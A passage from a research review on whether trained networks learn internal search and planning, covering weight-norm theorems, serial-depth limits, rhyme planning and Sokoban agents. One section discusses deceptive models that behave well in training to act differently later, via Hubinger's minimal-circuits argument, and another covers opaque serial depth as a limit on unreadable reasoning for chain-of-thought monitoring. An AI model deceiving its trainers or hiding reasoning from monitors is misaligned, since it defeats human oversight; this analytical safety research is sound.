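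Vendrov did not accept the compression argument, at least for current machine learning. He wrote that networks generalise because training with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly after each training step, finds solutions with a low L2 norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights). He said that a low norm isn't the same as a short description (low Kolmogorov complexity), but that it would be a crux for him if the two turned out to exert roughly the same pressure.

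### Is a low weight norm a short description?

Theorems published since then give opposite answers for networks with and without loops.

Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, studied looped transformers, which can run the same layers as many times as a problem requires. Every weight in them is a multiple of a fixed step δ. For a function f with a large Kolmogorov complexity K(f), the smallest sum of squared weights that can compute f, in units of δ², is approximately

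K(f) / log₂ K(f)

The logarithm appears because each non-zero weight carries information in its position as well as its value. By this formula, a million-bit program needs a sum of about 50,000 and a thousand-bit program a sum of about 100. So in these networks a low norm does mean a short program, as the compression argument requires. But the norm does not depend on running time, since the network can loop for as long as it needs to. The theorem also describes the best possible network, which gradient descent may not find.

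*Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation* (Jacot, 2025) studies networks without loops in which each layer adds its output to a running total, as transformer layers do. In these networks, a weighted sum of the sizes of the weights tracks circuit size, the number of elementary logic gates needed to compute a function to a given accuracy. Circuits have no loops, so a step that a program repeats a million times has to appear a million times in the circuit. A program for extensive search runs for far more steps than it has instructions, and Jacot notes that small circuits are a poor substitute for short programs in such cases.

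The earlier example compared a million bits of stored answers with a thousand-bit program that searches for a trillion steps. The search is about 500 times smaller by Musat's measure, but the stored answers are roughly a million times smaller by circuit size. The same pressure towards small weights could therefore favour search in a looped network and stored answers in an ordinary one.

Jacot's result is too loose to prove this for ordinary networks. It guarantees only that minimising the weighted sum gives a circuit no larger than about the square of the smallest one, so if the smallest circuit has size one million, the result could be as large as about a trillion. The weighted sum also differs from the norm that weight decay reduces.

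Experiments suggest that real training doesn't reliably find short programs, even in recurrent networks. In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) started from small recurrent networks that already predicted the symbols of an artificial language perfectly, then let an evolutionary algorithm alter them under different penalties. A suitable penalty should have left the networks unchanged or shortened them without reducing their accuracy.

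In a language of correctly nested round and square brackets, the starting network took 579 bits to describe. Under a penalty on description length, it shrank to 327 bits and its error on new strings was 2% above the theoretical minimum, while under a penalty on squared weights, it grew to 2,248 bits and its error was 21% above the minimum. Much of the extra error came from changes to the architecture. When Abudy and colleagues allowed only the weights to change, error was much closer to the minimum. In a simpler language with only round brackets, for example, error under the squared-weight penalty fell from 10.7% to 1.2% above the minimum. Gradient descent with the usual penalties also moved networks away from perfect solutions in the three languages where the researchers could use it.

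These results are compatible with Musat's theorem because Musat's weights are all multiples of δ, whereas Abudy and colleagues allowed any fraction. When any fraction is allowed, a small weight can contain a lot of information. For example, 0.02234 is smaller than 0.1, but as a fraction it is 1,117/50,000, which takes many more bits to write down than 1/10.

Penalising description length directly isn't practical with gradient descent. *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (2024) shows that such a penalty jumps irregularly as the weights change, whereas the usual penalties change smoothly.

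#### The argument from volume

Training might favour policies with short descriptions even without a penalty on length. According to johnswentworth, a policy that needs fewer parameters leaves more of them free to vary. If a network has n parameters with k possible values each and a policy fixes m of them, k^(n − m) settings produce that policy. With 16 possible values, a policy that fixes 100 fewer parameters than another has 16¹⁰⁰ times as many settings, so training is more likely to find it.

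Vendrov replied that if this were true, developers should be able to shrink the language model GPT-3 by a factor of 10 to 100, but that its performance dropped sharply beyond a factor of about 2. Much smaller models have since outperformed GPT-3, but they had more data and better training, so they don't test his point directly. Lucius Bushnaq gave a better answer in the same discussion, arguing that even if half of all directions in the space of weights are free, they may be mixtures of many weights, in which case no individual weight can be removed.

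The evidence from randomly chosen weights is mixed. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) discusses experiments by Mingard and colleagues in which small networks with random weights mostly computed simple functions. The paper accepts that finding but argues that it is of little use as a stand-in for a universal preference for short programs. Musat found that, among very large looped networks with independent random weights, either almost none had a small norm or almost none produced any output. This result is partial, but it gives the volume argument no support in the networks where low norm and short description agree best.

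### The speed prior and minimal circuits

A prior assigns weights to programs before any data come in. A simplicity prior halves a program's weight for every extra bit of length, while a speed prior gives less weight to programs that take longer to run. Some researchers hoped that a preference for speed would rule out deceptive models, which behave well in training so that they can behave differently later. Unlike an honest model, a deceptive one has to spend time checking whether training is over.

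Evan Hubinger's post *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* argues that this hope can fail, using the smallest circuit for a task as a stand-in for the fastest program. The argument runs as follows:

1. Assume that for some set of tasks, the smallest circuit that does well on average works by searching for a good policy and then running it. The tasks might include classifying images from a few labelled examples, which people solve by machine learning.
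2. Assume that on at least one of these tasks, the search returns a deceptive policy.
3. Combine all the tasks into one, in which chance decides which of the original tasks the circuit faces.
4. A circuit's score on the combined task is its average score on the original ones, so the same circuit is still the smallest that does well enough. It is deceptive whenever the bad task comes up.

If the assumptions hold, there is a task whose smallest circuit is deceptive. This can happen because a fast search doesn't necessarily select fast policies, so a penalty on the circuit's size doesn't carry over to the policies it finds.

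The argument assumes that small circuits search, rather than showing it. One commenter noticed that the proof doesn't use this assumption. It also doesn't use any property of deception, so it would work equally well for a circuit that plays bad chess. Hubinger answered that the assumption about search makes the rest plausible. But Hubinger and colleagues had themselves speculatively conjectured that the smallest circuit for a problem can never be a mesa-optimizer, which would make the post's first assumption false.

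Another commenter asked why the smallest circuit wouldn't just contain the policy that the search would find. Hubinger answered that a table of policies grows with the number of tasks, while a learning procedure stays the same size. This is convincing against a plain table. If 30 yes-or-no facts describe a problem, a table needs about a billion entries. A search that takes a million steps fits in a much smaller circuit, with some tens of millions of gates, although looking up an entry would be faster. The commenter accepted this but still expected the fastest solution to be a combination of very good heuristics, which the post doesn't rule out.

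### Variety does more of the work than efficiency

The maze example helps to separate the effects of scarce storage and scarce compute. If the number of mazes grows but the network stays the same size, its weights can no longer hold a route for every maze, and it needs some method that covers many mazes. Scarce storage therefore pushes towards search, but mainly when there is a lot of variety to store. Scarce compute by itself pushes towards stored routes, because they still work for a fixed set of mazes when the compute allowed per answer shrinks, while search becomes harder to fit in.

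In a comment on the same post, Thane Ruthenis argued that variety also selects for generality directly, however strongly the training method favours simplicity. Agents in the real world often face situations unlike any that have come up before, so they can't have memorised the answers. If failure is fatal, only agents that can handle new situations survive. This pressure would be stronger still for agents that had to cope with entirely new environments. Ruthenis noted that machine learning already applies some of it by not repeating training examples.

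This seems to be the strongest argument for general methods, because it doesn't depend on weight norms or description length. But a general method need not be a search. Someone who keeps one hand on the wall will get out of any maze whose walls all connect to the outer boundary, even an unfamiliar one, without comparing routes. The rule is short and needs almost no computation, but the route may be very long. Variety therefore favours search over such rules only when the score depends on finding good plans and no simple rule finds them.

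### Where the predictions differ

Since Vendrov's concession, both sides expect recurrent networks trained on varied puzzles to learn something like A*, so finding it there wouldn't decide between them. Networks without recurrence are a better test. The arguments from variety and problem relaxation still imply that these networks will learn to search if they are large enough, whereas the arguments from fixed compute and separate weights imply that they will learn mostly specialised rules.

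The two views also imply different errors. A network that searches should do worst on problems that require looking far ahead, even if such problems were common in training. If a network relies on specialised rules, its errors should depend more on how rare a situation was in training, and problems that require long plans could be easy if they follow a familiar pattern. Extra computing steps on a hard problem should help a searching network more.

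If a network uses one retargetable search, researchers should be able to find where it represents its goal, replace that goal, and get a competent plan for the new one. If the network has separate rules for each common goal, the same edit should work for some goals and fail for others.

Changing the constraints would test whether a network can generate heuristics. Suppose some doors in a familiar kind of maze now open in only one direction, and the network can see which. A network that relaxes problems could compute a new estimate of the remaining distance that accounts for the doors. A network with fixed heuristics would keep using the old estimate and go to doors it can't open.

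An experiment could also vary weight decay to test whether the norm matters in practice as it does in the theorems by Musat and Jacot. If it does, stronger weight decay should make search more likely in looped networks and long searches less likely in networks without loops. If weight decay makes no difference in either kind of network, the compression argument is much weaker for networks trained by gradient descent.

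## How much planning fits into one pass through a network

A network without recurrence has to finish any internal search before its last layer. Developers fix the number of layers before training, so the network can't add more for a harder problem. Mathematical results suggest that a few dozen layers could be enough to plan very far ahead, but in experiments, trained networks plan only a small fraction as far.

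### Why the number of layers limits serial depth

In a transformer, every token has its own column of activations. At each layer, a column can read from the columns of other tokens, and all the columns update at the same time. A piece of information therefore goes through at most as many steps in one pass as there are layers. A longer prompt adds columns without raising this limit.

Complexity theorists describe this kind of machine with a class of circuits called TC0. Each gate in these circuits can read any number of bits and computes "and", "or", "not" or "majority", which outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1. The number of gates may grow with the length of the input, for example as its square, but the number that must act one after another stays the same. Such circuits can still multiply two long numbers or sort a list, because these jobs split into parts that run in parallel.

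*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) builds on an earlier proof by William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal that one forward pass of a transformer stays within TC0 if its numerical precision grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. The same limit applies to any procedure that runs the model a fixed number of times. If a task needs more and more serial steps as its inputs get longer, a fixed number of layers will fail at some input length, but the theorem doesn't specify that length.

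### Doubling the reach at every layer

For one kind of planning, Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, work out how far a given number of layers can reach. The prompt lists the edges of a directed graph, which is like a map of one-way streets, and names a start and a goal. The model then writes out a depth-first search one junction at a time. It follows streets until it gets stuck, then backs up and tries another. Before it writes each move, the forward pass can check which of the next junctions lead to the goal within some number of steps. Ma and Sojoudi prove that a transformer with k layers, where k is at least 3, can look ahead

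1 + 2ᵏ⁻³

steps. The weights they construct work as follows:

1. The first layer brings the two ends of each street together in one column.
2. The second layer lists, for each junction, the junctions one step away.
3. Each later layer except the last doubles the reach of these lists. If every junction has a list of the junctions within 4 steps, then merging the lists of all the junctions on one list gives everything within 8.
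4. The last layer checks whether the goal is on the list of any unvisited neighbour of the current junction. If so, the model moves to that neighbour. If not, it continues with ordinary depth-first search.

That leaves k − 3 layers for doubling, so the lists reach 2ᵏ⁻³ steps. The extra 1 is the move from the current junction to its neighbour.

| Layers | Steps of look-ahead |
|---|---|
| 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 |
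| 6 | 9 |
| 8 | 33 |
| 12 | 513 |
| 20 | 131,073 |

By this formula, a 40-layer model such as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash could look ahead more than 137 billion steps. Its width would limit it long before that, because each column needs a few numbers for every junction on the map. The check also gives only a yes-or-no answer. It doesn't find the shortest route, and it doesn't guarantee a shorter search in the worst case.

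The formula describes what one hand-built set of weights can do, not what trained models do. Ma and Sojoudi note that large trained models seem to search approximately and with heuristics. Their training results cover only a two-layer network without look-ahead, whose first layer they set by hand. This network learned ordinary depth-first search from well-chosen examples and could run it on unfamiliar graphs.

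The formula is not an upper limit either. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* that a simplified transformer with L layers can tell which nodes are connected in graphs up to 3ᴸ steps across. Six layers can therefore handle 729 steps, compared with 9 in the table, although deciding whether a route exists is a different task from choosing each move.

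### Tasks that one pass can't do

A transformer can look far ahead on a map because it can extend the lists for all junctions at once. Other tasks are harder to split into parts that can be done at the same time. He et al. define the ceiling of a task as the best average accuracy that any shallow circuit can reach on it. If the ceiling is 1, a single pass can in principle be enough. On what they call a maximally serial task, the ceiling falls to the accuracy of guessing as the inputs get longer.

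Their main example is the word problem of a mathematical group called A5, which can be pictured as the 60 rotations that bring a twenty-sided die back into the same outline. The input is a list of n rotations, and the task is to find the single rotation that has the same effect as doing them all in order. The order can change the result, so a circuit can't just add up the angles, as it could if all the rotations were around one axis. Combining neighbouring rotations in pairs would work, but it would take 7 rounds for a list of 128 and more for longer lists. A 2013 result by Eric Miles and Emanuele Viola limits TC0 circuits to about 1 correct answer in 60, on the widely held assumption that TC0 is weaker than circuits whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length.

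A chain of thought gets around the ceiling because every token adds another pass. But if someone replaces the finished chain with filler or other text that doesn't depend on the chain's content, the answer comes from a fixed number of passes. Its accuracy then can't exceed the ceiling, however the model was trained.

He and colleagues tested this on small transformers trained from scratch. Models that wrote down the combined rotation after every item solved every list, up to 128 items. When the researchers replaced these written steps with filler, random tokens or a template, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the 1.7% expected from guessing. Models that wrote no steps could follow a list for about 8 rotations with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight. Each doubling of the number of layers let them follow lists nearly four times as long, which is much slower than exponential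 growth. The eight-layer figure may be too low, though, because no list was longer than 128 items.

Trained models also sometimes did less than their depth allows. On an easier group, where a shallow circuit can always compute the answer, models that wrote down no intermediate results were right only a quarter of the time at length 128, because training didn't produce the full circuit. Models that wrote down fewer intermediate results than there were rotations stayed at chance. Depth alone probably doesn't explain this, since four layers can combine about 30 rotations in one pass.

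#### Mathematics without the chain

He and colleagues then had four open reasoning models, with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, solve mathematics problems. After each model finished its reasoning, the researchers replaced that reasoning with filler text and made the model answer immediately. Accuracy fell by 52 to 60 percentage points on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. On two years of AIME, a harder competition for American school students, the accuracy of the largest model, Qwen3-32B, fell by 69 and 82 points.

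Shuffling the sentences of the chain changed accuracy by at most 0.045, while shuffling its individual tokens lowered accuracy as much as removing the chain did. The last pass therefore seems to do little more than find the sentence that contains the answer.

The losses measure how much these models depend on writing out a chain, but not how serial the mathematics is. The ceiling for these problems is unknown, and the theorem implies only that it is at least as high as the accuracy that remains without a chain, which was 0.13 to 0.33 on MATH-500. Another model might solve more of them in one pass, since some models in the same study scored far below a known ceiling. Qwen3 models given the rotation puzzle in words scored at most 3% without a chain, even on lists of four rotations, and they did no better on groups with a ceiling of 1.

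### Opaque serial depth

The ceiling theorems are about growth, so they don't give a figure for a particular model. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes a measure that does, called opaque serial depth. It is the length of the longest computation a model can do without an intermediate step that people can read. In an ordinary language model, every written token counts as readable, so the measure covers one forward pass.

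Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate the measure by breaking the network down into operations on at most two numbers, such as a single addition, and counting the operations in the longest sequence that must happen in order. Adding up 1,024 numbers counts as 10 steps, because a circuit can add them in pairs, then add the sums in pairs, and so on. Strictly, the measure is the depth of the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. Finding that circuit is generally intractable, so they give upper bounds.

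For Google's Gemma 3 models, the bounds run from 4,490 steps for the model with 1 billion weights to 11,662 for the one with 27 billion. For the larger model and a text of T tokens, the formula is

11,322 + 20 × log₂ T

so doubling the length of the text adds only 20 steps. Each step is tiny. The model has 62 layers, which comes to about 190 steps per layer, so 11,662 steps allow far fewer than 11,662 steps of planning. By comparison, a chain of thought of 10,000 tokens allows up to about 117 million steps, with a readable token at least every 11,662. Brown-Cohen and colleagues want to keep it that way, because people can then monitor long reasoning by reading it. Recurrence from token to token would let unreadable computation grow with the length of the text.

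The measure depends on a judgement about what counts as readable, and a large value doesn't mean that a model uses its depth for planning. Depth may still matter for planning that is harder than finding a route. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that, under widely believed conjectures, shallow circuits can't solve the problem of planning when actions have chance outcomes.

### Finding a procedure and carrying it out

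*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) tested how much planning language models learn by themselves to do within one pass. The tests used star graphs, in which several branches of equal length lead out from a centre. The prompt lists the edges and names the end of one branch as the target, and the model must name the first node on that branch. All the branches look alike from the centre, so a model that doesn't connect the target to the centre can only guess.

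Xu and colleagues trained each model on branches of a single length and scored only its final answer, so training gave no credit for a partial search. If the target is six steps away and a network traces the route back for four of them, it still has to guess. Hubinger and colleagues had described this problem with half-built searches.

Xu and colleagues counted a model as able to plan at a given depth if it did detectably better than guessing for at least one number of branches.

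| Model | Method | Greatest depth |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with 8 layers and 1.6 million weights | Trained from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | Fine-tuned | 3 |
| Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's GPT-4o | Fine-tuned | 5 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Examples in the prompt, reasoning switched off | 7 |

Larger models did much better on graphs with many branches but only slightly better on graphs with long ones. The small transformer has enough layers for 33 steps by Ma and Sojoudi's construction, but it failed at four, and making it deeper or wider didn't help. During training, the models first learned to name any neighbour of the centre, which is no better than guessing. They then either learned the whole procedure and reached perfect accuracy or, in the small transformer's case, started to memorise the training graphs.

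Models that Xu and colleagues trained on branches of six, seven or eight steps never did better than chance. But models that had learned the procedure on shorter branches could use it on branches of up to eight steps. So models could carry out the procedure on branches that were too long for them to learn it from. When they failed on longer branches, they often named a node on the correct branch that was too far from the centre, as if they had traced back from the target and stopped too soon.

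Models trained to write out the steps from the target back to the centre solved branches of twenty steps after only 20 training updates. The researchers also got the small transformer to do six steps internally on graphs with two branches by gradually removing the written steps during training.

Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) got better results with even fewer layers in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*. They trained six-layer transformers on varied graphs, with the required look-ahead spread evenly from short to long. The networks became almost perfect at every distance, and Xu and colleagues credit them with at least 15 steps in one pass. That is more than the 9 steps in Ma and Sojoudi's construction, although the studies measure look-ahead differently. A network trained on up to 12 steps also managed 13 and 14, but no more.

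The likely explanation is that short problems act as a curriculum. A network that can solve one-step problems needs only one more round of the same operation to solve two-step problems, and training rewards it at each stage. But the mix of short and long problems matters. When Saparov and colleagues trained a network on randomly drawn graphs, nearly all the graphs needed only one or two steps, and the network did badly on problems that needed five.

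Ye and colleagues found a related effect when the training data includes problems that are too hard for the network. In their analysis, graphs that the network has enough layers to handle push training towards the exact algorithm, while graphs beyond its capacity push it towards a heuristic based on how many edges each node has. When they removed the graphs that were too hard, the networks learned the algorithm.

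At least in this task, when the compute per answer stays fixed, adding harder problems that don't fit into one pass favours heuristics, even for the problems that do fit.

Even with a good curriculum, Saparov and colleagues found that larger graphs were harder to learn, and that neither adding weights nor writing out the steps solved this. Ordinary text presumably also mixes easy and hard problems, but the models Xu and colleagues tested reached only three to five steps without examples in the prompt. Either text doesn't contain the right series of problems, or models learn other things from it first.

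### Planning ahead in ordinary text

Writing a rhyme takes some preparation, because the words before it have to lead up to it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found that Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku plans ahead to some extent when it writes verse, although the company had guessed that it wrote word by word without much forethought. They broke the model's activations down into features, each of which responds to one concept. In the first line of one poem, a man sees a carrot and has "to grab it". A feature for "rabbit" was active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, and the second line ended with that word.

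Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. They also suppressed these features and activated features for other words. Jacopin (2026) reports in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* that the new word appeared in the line in 70% of 25 poems, and that the edit worked only at the line break.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, looked for the same thing in Alibaba's Qwen-3 models. They count a model as planning only if its representation of a word causes it both to write that word later (forward planning) and to write words that lead up to it (backward planning). In a simple test, the model continues the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is" and has to choose "an" because "accountant" comes next. The model with 14 billion weights usually chose "an" where it was needed, while the smallest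 models always chose "a". Suppressing the features for the planned word made "an" less likely, and strengthening them in models that had failed made it more likely.

In rhyming couplets, the Qwen models planned forward but hardly backward. They wrote most of the second line with little preparation, then retrieved the rhyme sound from the first line near the end. When Hanna and Ameisen replaced the stored sound with a different one, the 14-billion-parameter model rhymed with the new sound about 40% of the time, compared with about 60% for its normal rhymes. But the words leading up to the rhyme didn't suit the new sound any better than the original words did. In a few poems the model planned a short phrase, for example by activating a feature for "night" before it wrote "in the night".

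Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested whether models use the plans that a probe can decode. They studied Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3 at up to 70 billion weights. In the largest models of all three families, a probe could decode the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break. When Ma and Rui replaced those activations with ones from a poem with a different rhyme, Gemma-3-27B changed its rhyme up to 63% of the time. The replacement had almost no effect in the other models, including the much larger Llama model, which took the sound directly from the last word of the first line. A rhyme can therefore be decodable at the line break even if the model doesn't use that information later.

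In Gemma-3-27B, five attention heads, the components that move information between columns, did most of the copying to the line break. Ma and Rui used only five pairs of prompts, so the 63% is uncertain, but the difference between models is large. Jacopin likewise found that edits at the line break had no effect in two small open models; their choice of rhyme depended on the last token before they began to write. A couplet may not require much planning. Maar, Paperno and colleagues note in *What's the plan?* (2026) that quite simple programs had already produced passable rhymed verse.

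These abilities look like separate skills. Hanna and Ameisen found different mechanisms for choosing "an" and for rhyming, and they think models learn to plan in the cases where planning reduces training loss enough. Standard training on text may weaken the pressure to plan, because it supplies the correct earlier words even when the model would have chosen badly. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning on a model's own output could strengthen that pressure.

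### Which of these mechanisms are searches?

The graph networks of Saparov and colleagues come closest to explicit search. The researchers altered individual links between columns and traced which ones affected the answer. They found that the network works on all nodes at once, building up a set of the nodes reachable from each one layer by layer. It can then choose a next node whose set contains the goal. This amounts to testing several options and choosing one, all within one pass. The method works for any goal on the map, so it is general within that narrow domain. But the network never scores one complete route against another.

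The star-graph procedure is look-ahead without search. In the small transformer, attention concentrated on the path from the target back to the centre. Each node on a branch has only one node before it, so a network that works backwards from the target never has to compare alternatives.

The rhyming models have plans, some of which affect what they write, but nobody has shown that the models find these plans by search. The closest evidence comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which features for several candidate words can be active at the line break. Lindsey and colleagues' edits show that the chosen word affects the line, but not that the model works out a line for each candidate and compares the results. It could instead recall words that rhyme and fit the subject.

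To find such a comparison, researchers have to look for the options that a model rejects. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) describes recordings from rats at a fork in a maze, in which the position encoded by their brain cells moved ahead along one path and then the other. Sion looked for traces of unchosen paths in a language model. A probe of the activations did worse than a baseline that used only the prompt and the model's choice. In a stricter test, pairs of mazes differed in which of two unchosen paths continued, and the probe was right 52% of the time, against 50% for guessing. A different probe might have found the other paths, so Sion doesn't conclude that the model ignored them.

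## Planning learned by a recurrent network in Sokoban

Sion looked for rejected options in a language model and didn't find them. Other researchers found some in a much smaller network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. They traced much of the network's planning to individual weights. This is probably the best-understood case of a network learning to plan without a planning module.

### Moves that can't be undone

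A Sokoban player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and a box in a narrow corridor may block the player from the area behind it. One bad push can make a level unsolvable long before the player notices. Someone who always pushes the nearest box onto the nearest target will fail many levels by making moves that looked like progress.

*SokoBench* (2026) describes Sokoban as PSPACE-complete. This means it is at least as hard as any other problem that a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. No known method solves every level quickly.

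Memorised solutions don't help much either, because a computer can generate new levels without end. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained networks on 900,000 levels and tested them on new ones. Each level had four boxes on a 10×10 board, including the outer walls. They also made medium and hard sets by keeping only levels that earlier networks had failed to solve. Computer-generated levels like these resemble the randomised mazes that Vendrov allowed as an exception to his objection, so search in this network would not refute that objection.

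### The network

Guez and colleagues at DeepMind called their design DRC, for Deep Repeated ConvLSTM. Later researchers have studied the DRC(3,3) version most, which is named for its three recurrent layers and three runs per move. Each layer has 32 channels, which are grids with one number for each square of the board. A layer computes a square's new values from that square and its eight neighbours, using the same weights everywhere. Information therefore spreads one square at a time, apart from a few summary numbers that each layer sends to the whole board. The channels keep their values between moves, and an output stage uses the final grids to choose a move.

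The DRC design includes no rules of the game, no simulator and no procedure for comparing moves. It still did better than networks whose structure imitates a planning algorithm. After a billion training steps, DRC(3,3) solved 99% of new levels, while three of those networks solved between 56% and 84%. DRC(3,3) had trained only on levels with four boxes, but its success rate fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven.

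Guez and colleagues also varied how the network gets its nine layers of computation per move. A network that ran a single layer nine times did worse than DRC(3,3). A network with nine separate layers learned more slowly at first but ended up slightly better than DRC(3,3) on medium levels (94% against 91.5%). So reusing weights within a move was not essential, although all these networks reuse weights from one move to the next.

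The network with nine separate layers solved 80% of the hard levels in less than 48 minutes. A search program guided by a smaller network solved 94% of them but took 10 hours, more than 12 times as long.

Extra computation per move reduced memorisation when training was less varied. When Guez and colleagues trained on only 10,000 levels, DRC(3,3)'s success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on the training levels. The difference was 33.5 points for a version with one layer that ran once per move.

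### How the network builds a plan

Taufeeque and colleagues trained their own DRC(3,3) in 2024 and used probes to read its plans. In 2025, they found that the plans can be read without one. Of the 96 channels in the three layers, 59 are path channels, which hold future moves. Some show where boxes will go, some show where the player will go, and some combine several directions. For example, a high value in a "box right" channel means the network will push a box to the right when one is on that square. A route appears as a chain of such values, such as two squares of "down" followed by two of "right".

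Two boxes may have to cross the same square in different directions at different times. The network handles this with short-term channels for moves up to about 10 steps ahead and long-term channels for moves about 10 to 50 steps ahead. The later push stays in a long-term channel until the earlier one is over, and then moves to a short-term channel.

The network builds a route as follows:

1. **It starts at both ends.** Weights that respond to boxes, targets and the player switch on the path channels in the squares next to them.
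2. **It extends the pieces.** Other weights copy a high value to the next square, forwards from a box and backwards from a target. They copy more strongly in a straight line than around a corner, so a path tends to turn only when something blocks it.
3. **It marks obstacles.** Walls produce negative values in the path channels, which stop the path there. Similar signals keep a path from running past a target.
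4. **It undoes dead ends.** The weights that extend a path also copy negative values back along it. The path weakens from the blocked end until another direction can take over at an earlier junction.
5. **It chooses between routes.** Where two short-term channels give different directions for the same square, each one suppresses the other, and the stronger one wins.
6. **It turns the route into moves.** The player's channels copy the box's route, shifted by one square because the player stands behind the box. They add a path from the player to the box, and further channels pick out the next move.

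In one 20×20 level, a path that started at the target reached a junction and went straight on, because straight extension is stronger than turning. It hit a wall, turned and hit another wall. The negative value from the second wall travelled back to the junction and weakened the first direction. The path then took the other branch and joined the path from the box.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested this account by changing the negative values at the second wall to positive ones. The path no longer weakened, and the network planned a route through the wall. They repeated the test on cases, drawn from 512 levels, where a planned move had suddenly faded next to a negative value. The change prevented the fading in 85.1% of cases in long-term channels and 48.9% in short-term ones. The short-term figure may be lower partly because negative values have other uses in those channels, such as the competition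 between routes.

The researchers also tested the competition between routes on a level with two equally good ones. Normally one route became slightly stronger and the other disappeared within two steps. After they cut the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active. Four other networks, trained from different random starting weights, developed similar path channels and extension weights, and most showed the same pattern of competition.

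### Evidence that the plans control the moves

A path channel could predict the network's moves without affecting them, so the researchers also interfered with the channels. In one experiment, they erased what certain channels had stored from the previous step but let the network recompute their values from the current board. Erasing the memory of the 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 other channels. Erasing a random 37 path channels, the same number as in the other group, still cut it by 41.3%.

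In another experiment, editing the box channels made the player take a different move 86.3% of the time. Editing the player's channels, which matter only when the player isn't pushing a box, did so 53.2% of the time.

The probes in the 2024 study had worked less well. When Taufeeque and colleagues used one to redirect a box, the box moved in their chosen direction 49.3% of the time. When they tried all three other directions, at least one worked 82.5% of the time. Many failures seem to have involved pushes that would have left the box stuck. When the researchers stopped editing, the network usually replaced the poor plan they had imposed with a better one.

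In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) found plans in a DRC(3,3) that they had trained separately. They used probes on the activations for each square to predict which way a box would next leave that square, or from which side the player would next enter it. Across the whole board, these predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

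They then made levels with a short route and a long one. They used the directions the probes had learned to edit the activations, marking the short route as unused and starting the plan along the long one. When they edited the last layer, the player took the long route in 98.8% of cases, and a box took it in 80.6%. Random edits of about the same size succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1% of cases.

The network's plans also changed when Bush and colleagues changed the board. In their examples, when a new wall blocked a planned route, the network found another. When they removed a wall and opened a shorter route, it sometimes switched and sometimes kept to the old plan. The network also planned routes on boards without a player, where it could not move anything.

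### Paying for time to think

Guez and colleagues tested whether the network could use extra computation by making the player stand still for up to 10 steps at the start of a level while the network kept running. The network solved about 5% more of the medium levels this way. Taufeeque and colleagues measured a gain of 4.7% with six of these extra steps, and a slight decline beyond 16.

Much of the gain comes from avoiding hasty pushes. On levels that the network solved only with the extra time, it would otherwise have put the first box on a target about four steps too early. Bush and colleagues built levels around this mistake, in which pushing a box onto the adjacent target at a corridor's entrance blocks the way to another box at the far end. To solve at least half of these levels, the network needed no thinking steps when the corridor was 2 squares long, but three when it was 14 squares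 long. The probes suggest that longer corridors took more steps because the network at first planned the bad push, and changed its plan when a path growing backwards from the far end of the corridor reached the entrance.

In normal play the network gets no thinking steps and cannot stand still. Instead, the player sometimes walks in a circle back to where it started without touching a box, which Taufeeque and colleagues call pacing. Each step loses 0.1 points and the board ends up unchanged, yet pacing was still common after two billion steps of training. They recorded 13,702 of these cycles on medium levels, and most of the cycles began within the first five moves.

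Several results suggest that most of this pacing serves to give the network time before a push that it couldn't take back:

- Plans were worse when a cycle began. On hard levels, the probe's predictions scored 51% there and 68% at comparable moments without a cycle, on a measure that counts both missed and false predictions.
- Plans improved faster during cycles, by 0.96 points per step compared with 0.60.
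- Six thinking steps at the start of a level removed about 75% of the early cycles.
- When the researchers replaced a cycle with the same number of thinking steps, the player then followed the same route for at least 30 moves in at least 60% of levels.

They also tested whether training rewards the delay itself. They trained new networks that could stand still, with a penalty between 0.05 and 0.1 points, while the penalty for a move stayed at 0.1. When the penalty for standing still was smaller, the networks did more of it and walked in fewer circles. The total number of steps in cycles, including standing still, stayed roughly the same. If the circles had been mistakes, a smaller penalty for waiting should not have reduced them. Some cycles remained, and these may well have been accidental.

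#### What the price does

The network can use only nine layers of computation per move, and it is penalized for each additional move. Pacing gives it more computation before it commits to a plan, but incurs the penalty for the extra moves. In this case, the penalty did not eliminate planning. The network still took extra time, mainly where its plan was poor, as Russell and Wefald's rule recommends.

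Pacing reduces the network's return through the step penalty and by delaying later rewards, which training discounted by 3% per step. This estimate assumes a level that needs 30 moves, the median for the training set, and counts only the 10 points for finishing and the penalty of 0.1 points per step. A player who gets stuck keeps incurring the penalty up to a limit of 120 steps. If the network solves the level, six steps of pacing reduce its discounted return by about 0.9 points, three quarters of which comes from receiving the 10 points later. If the chance of success without pacing is 50%, pacing increases the expected return only if it raises that chance above about 60%.

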